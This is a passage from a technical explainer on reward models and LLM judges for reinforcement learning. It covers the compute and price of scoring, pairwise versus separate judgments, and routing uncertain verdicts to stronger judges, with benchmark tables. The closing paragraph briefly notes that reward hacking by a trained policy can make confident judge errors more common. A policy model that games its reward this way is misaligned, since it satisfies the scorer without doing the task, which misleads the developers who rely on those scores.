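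Code checks gave mixed results. The next table shows performance on FollowBench, overall and for two types of constraint. Content constraints specify what an answer covers, for example by requiring it to discuss inflation.

| Checklist scored by | All | Format | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before DPO) | 71.4 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Programs only | 73.6 | 62.7 | 59.2 |
| Judge only | 73.8 | 68.7 | 55.2 |
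| Both | 75.3 | 64.0 | 66.4 |

Combining the judge with programs worked best overall, but the judge alone did better on format, where programs should have the advantage. That difference is about seven test cases, so it may be due to chance. When the team started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, adding programs lowered the FollowBench score from 55.3 to 51.7 percent and the Arena-Hard score from 23.1 to 19.4.

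A program can check its constraint correctly and still give a high score to a terrible response. In one of the paper's examples, the user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, and one of the two responses was a garbled string in several languages. The program and the judge without a checklist both gave it 100, while the judge with the checklist gave it 0. A program that counts words would also give full marks to 20 words of nonsense about the Moon, so training a policy only on that count would not reward it for explaining the Moon's phases.

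## What a judgment costs, and when to pass it to a stronger judge

A reinforcement learning run can need a million scores, so the cost of each score often determines which scorer a developer can use. Parameter count is a poor guide to that cost because it leaves out how much text the scorer reads and writes.

A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, for each token it processes. If a question and a response total 600 tokens, an 8B scalar model needs about 2 × 8 billion × 600 = 9.6 trillion operations to score them. A judge of the same size that also writes an 800-token assessment processes 1,400 tokens, which takes about 2.3 times as many operations.

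| Scorer | Tokens processed | Operations (trillions) | Relative to 8B scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B scalar model | 600 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| 8B judge, one written judgment | 1,400 | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| 70B scalar model | 600 | 84.0 | 8.8 |
| 32B judge, one written judgment | 1,400 | 89.6 | 9.3 |
| 8B judge, eight written judgments | 7,000 | 112.0 | 11.7 |

The 70B scalar model has more than twice as many parameters as the 32B judge but needs slightly fewer operations. Eight judgments from the 8B judge need more operations than one from the 32B judge, even if the system reads the prompt only once. Rereading the prompt for each judgment raises the multiple from 11.7 to 18.7. The rule of thumb leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention adds few operations at these lengths but many more for a long contract.

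Mixture-of-experts models further weaken the link between size and cost because they use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, so it needs fewer operations than a dense 70B model. The hardware must still hold all 671 billion in memory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish parameter counts for their closed models, so developers can compare those only by price, speed and accuracy.

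A long prompt can require more computation than a long assessment. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports the number of operations that small Qwen3 judges used on the first RewardBench. Turning on reasoning multiplied the count by 1.3 to 4.3, depending on the model and the task, while adding seven labelled examples to the prompt multiplied it by 7 to 10. For the 4B judge, reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.5 points and the examples by 4.5. But the count treats reading and writing as equally expensive, and a system can process the examples once and reuse the result, so they may cost much less in practice.

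### Scores or comparisons

Scoring N responses separately takes N judgments. Comparing every pair takes N(N − 1)/2, or twice that if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

| Responses | Separate scores | Every pair, one order | Knockout tournament or single reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 7 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 15 |
| 32 | 32 | 496 | 31 |

A comparison also uses more tokens than a separate score because it reads two responses. If the question is 200 tokens and each response is 400, a written comparison reads 1,000 tokens and writes 800, while a written score reads 600 and writes 800. Comparing all 28 pairs among eight responses then takes 50,400 tokens, while eight written scores take 11,200 and eight scalar scores, which only read, take 4,800.

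A knockout tournament compares responses in pairs and advances only the winners, so it takes N − 1 comparisons to pick a winner. This suits best-of-N selection, although one wrong verdict in the first round can eliminate the best response. The tournament suits GRPO less well because it leaves the order of the losers mostly unknown.

Another shortcut is to pick one response as a reference and compare the others with it. The result depends on which response the system picks. If Moon answer B is the reference, A and C both beat it and get the same reward, so the policy learns nothing about the word limit that C broke. If C is the reference, A wins and B loses, which gives the full order of A, C, B. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier work on this shortcut did not explicitly measure how much it reduces performance.

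IRPM is a trained generative reward model that scores each response without comparing it to others. It writes a critique of the response and rates the response from 0 to 10, though it learns from preference pairs in much the same way as PaTaRM. With eight responses per prompt, IRPM makes eight judgments. The IRPM paper's setup for RRM, a pairwise model, makes 32 because it compares each response with four sampled competitors. Eight responses form only 28 different pairs, so this setup judges some pairs more than once, and comparing every pair once would have taken four fewer judgments.

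### Time and price

Counting operations understates how long a model takes to write an assessment. It can read all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but it must write one token at a time, and the chip has to load the model's weights from memory for each new token.

In *RLBFF*, Nvidia's 2025 paper, the 32B model that wrote out its reasoning took over a hundred times as long as the 70B model that answered with one token. Using the same 8B model for both kinds of verdict, Wu and colleagues measured 0.12 seconds for a one-token verdict and 27 seconds for a written one, about 230 times as long. Their prompts averaged at least 600 tokens and they capped each judgment at 8,192 tokens, so the written verdicts needed at most about 15 times as many operations as the one-token verdicts.

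A busy server narrows the gap by batching requests, so it loads the weights once per batch. Song and colleagues compared three reward models built on Qwen3-32B, using the same preference data and hardware.

| Reward model | Hours to train it | Hours of reinforcement learning with it | Seconds of scoring per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 21 | 38 | 133 |
| IRPM, scoring responses separately | 82 | 47 | 210 |
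| RM-R1, comparing pairs | 60 | 108 | 560 |

Here the written scores took only 1.6 times as long as the scalar ones. IRPM took 22 hours longer to train than RM-R1 but saved 61 hours in a single reinforcement learning run. Reward model training used eight chips and reinforcement learning used 16, so the two stages together took 776 chip-hours for the scalar model, 1,408 for IRPM and 2,208 for RM-R1.

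The extra time improved accuracy. Averaged over RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a scalar model trained on the same data scored 71.6 percent, IRPM 77.1 and a pairwise generative model 77.7. In a separate test, Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B as the policy. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 47.9 to 54.0 percent with one IRPM score per response, and to 56.6 percent with the average of four.

On facts and instructions, however, Nvidia's slower 32B generative model had no visible advantage, despite taking a hundred times as long. *RLBFF* introduced PrincipleBench, a set of 487 human-labelled pairs with separate scores for factual accuracy and for meeting the prompt's requirements, which are not limited to hard constraints. The generative model scored 84.0 percent on both. The 70B one-token model scored 89.4 on accuracy and 90.0 on requirements, and an ordinary 70B scalar model scored 91.5 and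 90.7. These gaps are within sampling error and the base models differ, so the results don't show that writing before judging makes judgments worse.

Prices also reflect the cost of generating output tokens. The table applies the prices per million tokens that Nvidia's team collected in September 2025 to judgments with 600 input tokens and 800 output tokens.

| Model | Reading | Writing | One million judgments |
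|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | $0.018 | $0.072 | $68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $0.40 | $2.00 | $1,840 |
| o3-mini | $1.10 | $4.40 | $4,180 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $3.00 | $15.00 | $13,800 |

These prices are out of date, but each provider charged four or five times as much for writing a token as for reading one. Price is not a reliable measure of computation or accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 cost 27 times as much as Qwen3-32B, although the two use similar numbers of parameters per token, and Claude Haiku 4.5 beat the more expensive GPT-5.4 on Precise IF.

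A reward model has a one-off training cost that a prompted judge doesn't. Nvidia's one-token model took 24 hours to train on a machine with eight H100 chips, its ordinary scalar model took 30, and its generative model took 512. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, training the ordinary scalar model cost $720, which would buy 172,000 judgments from o3-mini at the prices above. A single reinforcement learning run can use more judgments than that.

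The cost of labels can greatly change this calculation. If a developer spent $400,000 on labels, roughly what Skywork's curation may have cost, the same money would buy about 96 million o3-mini judgments, more than most developers need.

### Asking the cheap model first

Many comparisons are easy, so a system can save money by using an expensive judge only when a cheap verdict looks doubtful. If a cheap verdict costs c, an expensive one costs C, and the system passes on a share q of the cases, the average cost is

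c + q · C.

If the 8B scalar model costs 1 unit per case and the 32B judge costs 9.3, running the scalar model on every case and passing 40 percent to the judge costs an average of 4.7 units, about half as much as using the judge every time. This works only if the system can tell which of the first model's verdicts are likely to be wrong. Lail and Markham's routing failed partly because variation between ratings was a weak sign of error. Three other systems use stronger signals, and in all three the first model sees both responses together.

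**CAMEL**, which Zhu and colleagues released in February 2026, is a 14B model that first names the better response in a single token. Its confidence is

c(x) = |log P(A) − log P(B)|,

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of the two verdicts. If c(x) is at least 5, the first verdict stands. A value of 5 means that one verdict is e⁵ ≈ 148 times as probable as the other, which puts its probability above 99 percent. Otherwise the model writes a reflection and gives a second verdict. To stop it from simply repeating itself, the developers trained it on two copies of each example, one starting with verdict A and one with verdict B, and rewarded only the final verdict.

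Across RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, CAMEL averaged 76.8 percent with one-token verdicts, 81.1 with the confidence rule and 82.9 when it always wrote a reflection. The paper's abstract gives 82.9 as CAMEL's score without explaining that this version always runs the compute-heavy reflection step.

The rule's savings depend on the benchmark. Compared with a stricter threshold of 7, the threshold of 5 cut the tokens written on RewardBench by 47 percent and lowered accuracy by 0.1 point. On RM-Bench, it cut tokens by 36 percent and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. On JudgeBench, it cut tokens by 24 percent, and accuracy was 1.1 points higher.

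One of the paper's examples is a question about F-centers, crystal defects in which an electron occupies the place of a missing negative ion. One response wrongly described a missing positive ion, and CAMEL's first verdict favoured it with a confidence of 1.62. That was below the threshold, so the model wrote a reflection, which identified the error, and then changed its verdict.

**Fast-Slow Thinking RM**, from March 2026, also uses one model for both steps, but it has two confidence signals. The first is the difference between the probabilities of the two verdicts, |P(A) − P(B)|. The second is the average of −log P over the 20 most probable tokens other than A and B, which is higher when less probability goes to these irrelevant tokens. The model writes out its reasoning only if both signals fall below their thresholds, which Wu and colleagues set at the average values for correct verdicts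 in the training data. For the 8B model, the first threshold is 0.642.

The 8B model averaged 77.6 percent on the same three benchmarks with fast verdicts, 84.2 with slow verdicts and 84.3 with the rule. With the rule, the model wrote 22.5 percent fewer tokens than with slow verdicts alone, and the average time fell from 26.1 to 19.1 seconds. The savings are modest because the rule still sent 61 percent of cases for a slow verdict. It cut the time by 44 percent on RewardBench but by only 9.5 percent on JudgeBench.

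This approach is weak on the knowledge questions in JudgeBench. The 8B model scored 62.6 percent on them with fast verdicts and 61.9 percent with slow ones, so reasoning didn't help. The rule still sent 97 percent of these cases to the slow step. With the 4B model, accuracy fell from 63.6 percent with fast verdicts to 57.7 percent with the rule, or about nine pairs out of 154. Low confidence can mean that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, so a developer who needs factual judgments should pass such cases to a model with more knowledge or one with access to documents.

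**Uncertainty-based routing** does use a separate, stronger judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained an 8B pairwise model on 6,766 preference pairs and passed its uncertain cases to DeepSeek-R1. Its uncertainty is

u = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ),

where φ is a list of numbers that represents the prompt and both responses, Σ is a matrix computed from the training pairs, and λ is a scaling constant. The term φᵀΣφ is small when a pair resembles the training data and large when it doesn't, so u is close to 1 for familiar pairs. The system calls DeepSeek-R1 whenever u exceeds a chosen threshold.

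This signal distinguishes two possible causes of a small probability gap. The two responses may be equally good, in which case a stronger judge adds little, or the pair may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case a stronger judge can help a lot. The method needs a pairwise model because adding the same amount to all of an ordinary scalar model's scores for a prompt doesn't change its loss. Two equally good scalar models could therefore give the same response very different scores, and their disagreement would not measure uncertainty.

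The next table shows the results on RM-Bench, with results for passing the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the stronger judge in brackets. The chat column covers the factual questions, and the hard column covers all pairs in which style favours the wrong answer.

| Pairs passed to DeepSeek-R1 | All | Chat | Hard | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 67.1 | 44.9 | 518 |
| 10.7% | 71.6 (70.0) | 69.6 (68.0) | 49.2 (48.0) | 1,113 (1,093) |
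| 26.7% | 76.6 (73.5) | 71.3 (69.6) | 56.9 (54.0) | 2,200 (1,979) |
| 44.1% | 81.9 (77.1) | 73.2 (70.1) | 65.3 (59.1) | 3,007 (2,615) |
| All | 88.1 | 76.8 | 78.9 | 5,642 |

Sending 44 percent of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 achieved 69 percent of the possible improvement in 53 percent of the time needed to send them all. DeepSeek-R1 took longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones, but routing by uncertainty was still the better use of time. On RewardBench, routing by uncertainty reached 90.6 percent accuracy in 540 seconds, while random routing reached 89.1 percent in 541 seconds.

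The benefit in reinforcement learning was smaller. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 20,000 prompts, with four responses to each. Its score on Arena-Hard was 24.5 percent before training and 28.1 percent after training with the weaker judge alone. Sending a selected 18 percent of the comparisons to the stronger judge raised the score to 29.8 percent, compared with 28.5 percent when a similar number were chosen at random. That 1.3-point difference on 500 prompts could easily be chance, and they didn't test the trained policy separately on facts or hard constraints.

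### When the cheap model is confidently wrong

When only low-confidence verdicts are passed on, the cheap model's confident mistakes never reach the second judge. If a share q of verdicts is passed on and a share e of the rest is wrong, the system's error rate is at least (1 − q) · e, however good the second judge is. Zhu and colleagues measured these confident errors at CAMEL's threshold of 5.

| Benchmark | Confident verdicts (%) | Wrong when confident (%) | Wrong when unsure (%) | Confident errors that reflection would fix (%) |
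|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 67.3 | 3.0 | 19.0 | 16.4 |
| RM-Bench | 58.7 | 12.5 | 37.3 | 43.9 |
| JudgeBench | 33.9 | 22.9 | 42.9 | 16.7 |

On JudgeBench, CAMEL gave its confident verdicts a probability above 99 percent, but 23 percent of them were wrong. Even if the second step corrected every verdict passed to it, the error rate would still be 7.8 percent on JudgeBench and 7.3 percent on RM-Bench. In one chemistry problem, two solutions differed only in the last step of the arithmetic. CAMEL chose the wrong one with a confidence of 7.5, or odds of about 1,800 to 1, but found the mistake when the developers forced it to reflect.

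Further reasoning by the same model leaves most confident errors uncorrected. Fast-Slow Thinking RM accepted 5,687 of 14,632 verdicts without further reasoning, and 214 of them were wrong. Slow thinking would have corrected only 64 of those 214. Fast and slow thinking use the same weights, so both can make the same mistake. A separate judge is more likely to correct such an error, but only if the rule sends it the case.

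Systematic biases are especially likely to cause confident errors. Suppose a scalar model has learned to prefer longer explanations and gives 3.0 to Moon answer C and zero to A. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives C a 95 percent chance of winning, so a rule that sends only close scores to a stronger judge would not send this pair. The uncertainty measure might miss the error too, because preference data contain many pairs in which the longer explanation won. In the RM-Bench results, sending 44 percent of pairs to the stronger judge still left the system 13.6 points behind DeepSeek-R1 on hard comparisons.

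A developer can run code checks for hard constraints on every response before any model scores it, which avoids relying on a model's confidence. Questions about recent events or supplied documents can go straight to a judge that has the right evidence, regardless of the cheap model's confidence.

The remaining confident errors are harder to find, but a developer can estimate how common they are by auditing a random sample. If a strong judge reviews 1,000 randomly chosen confident verdicts and finds 30 wrong, the error rate is about 3 percent, with a margin of error of 1 point, assuming the strong judge is right. Reinforcement learning needs repeated audits because reward hacking can make these errors more common.
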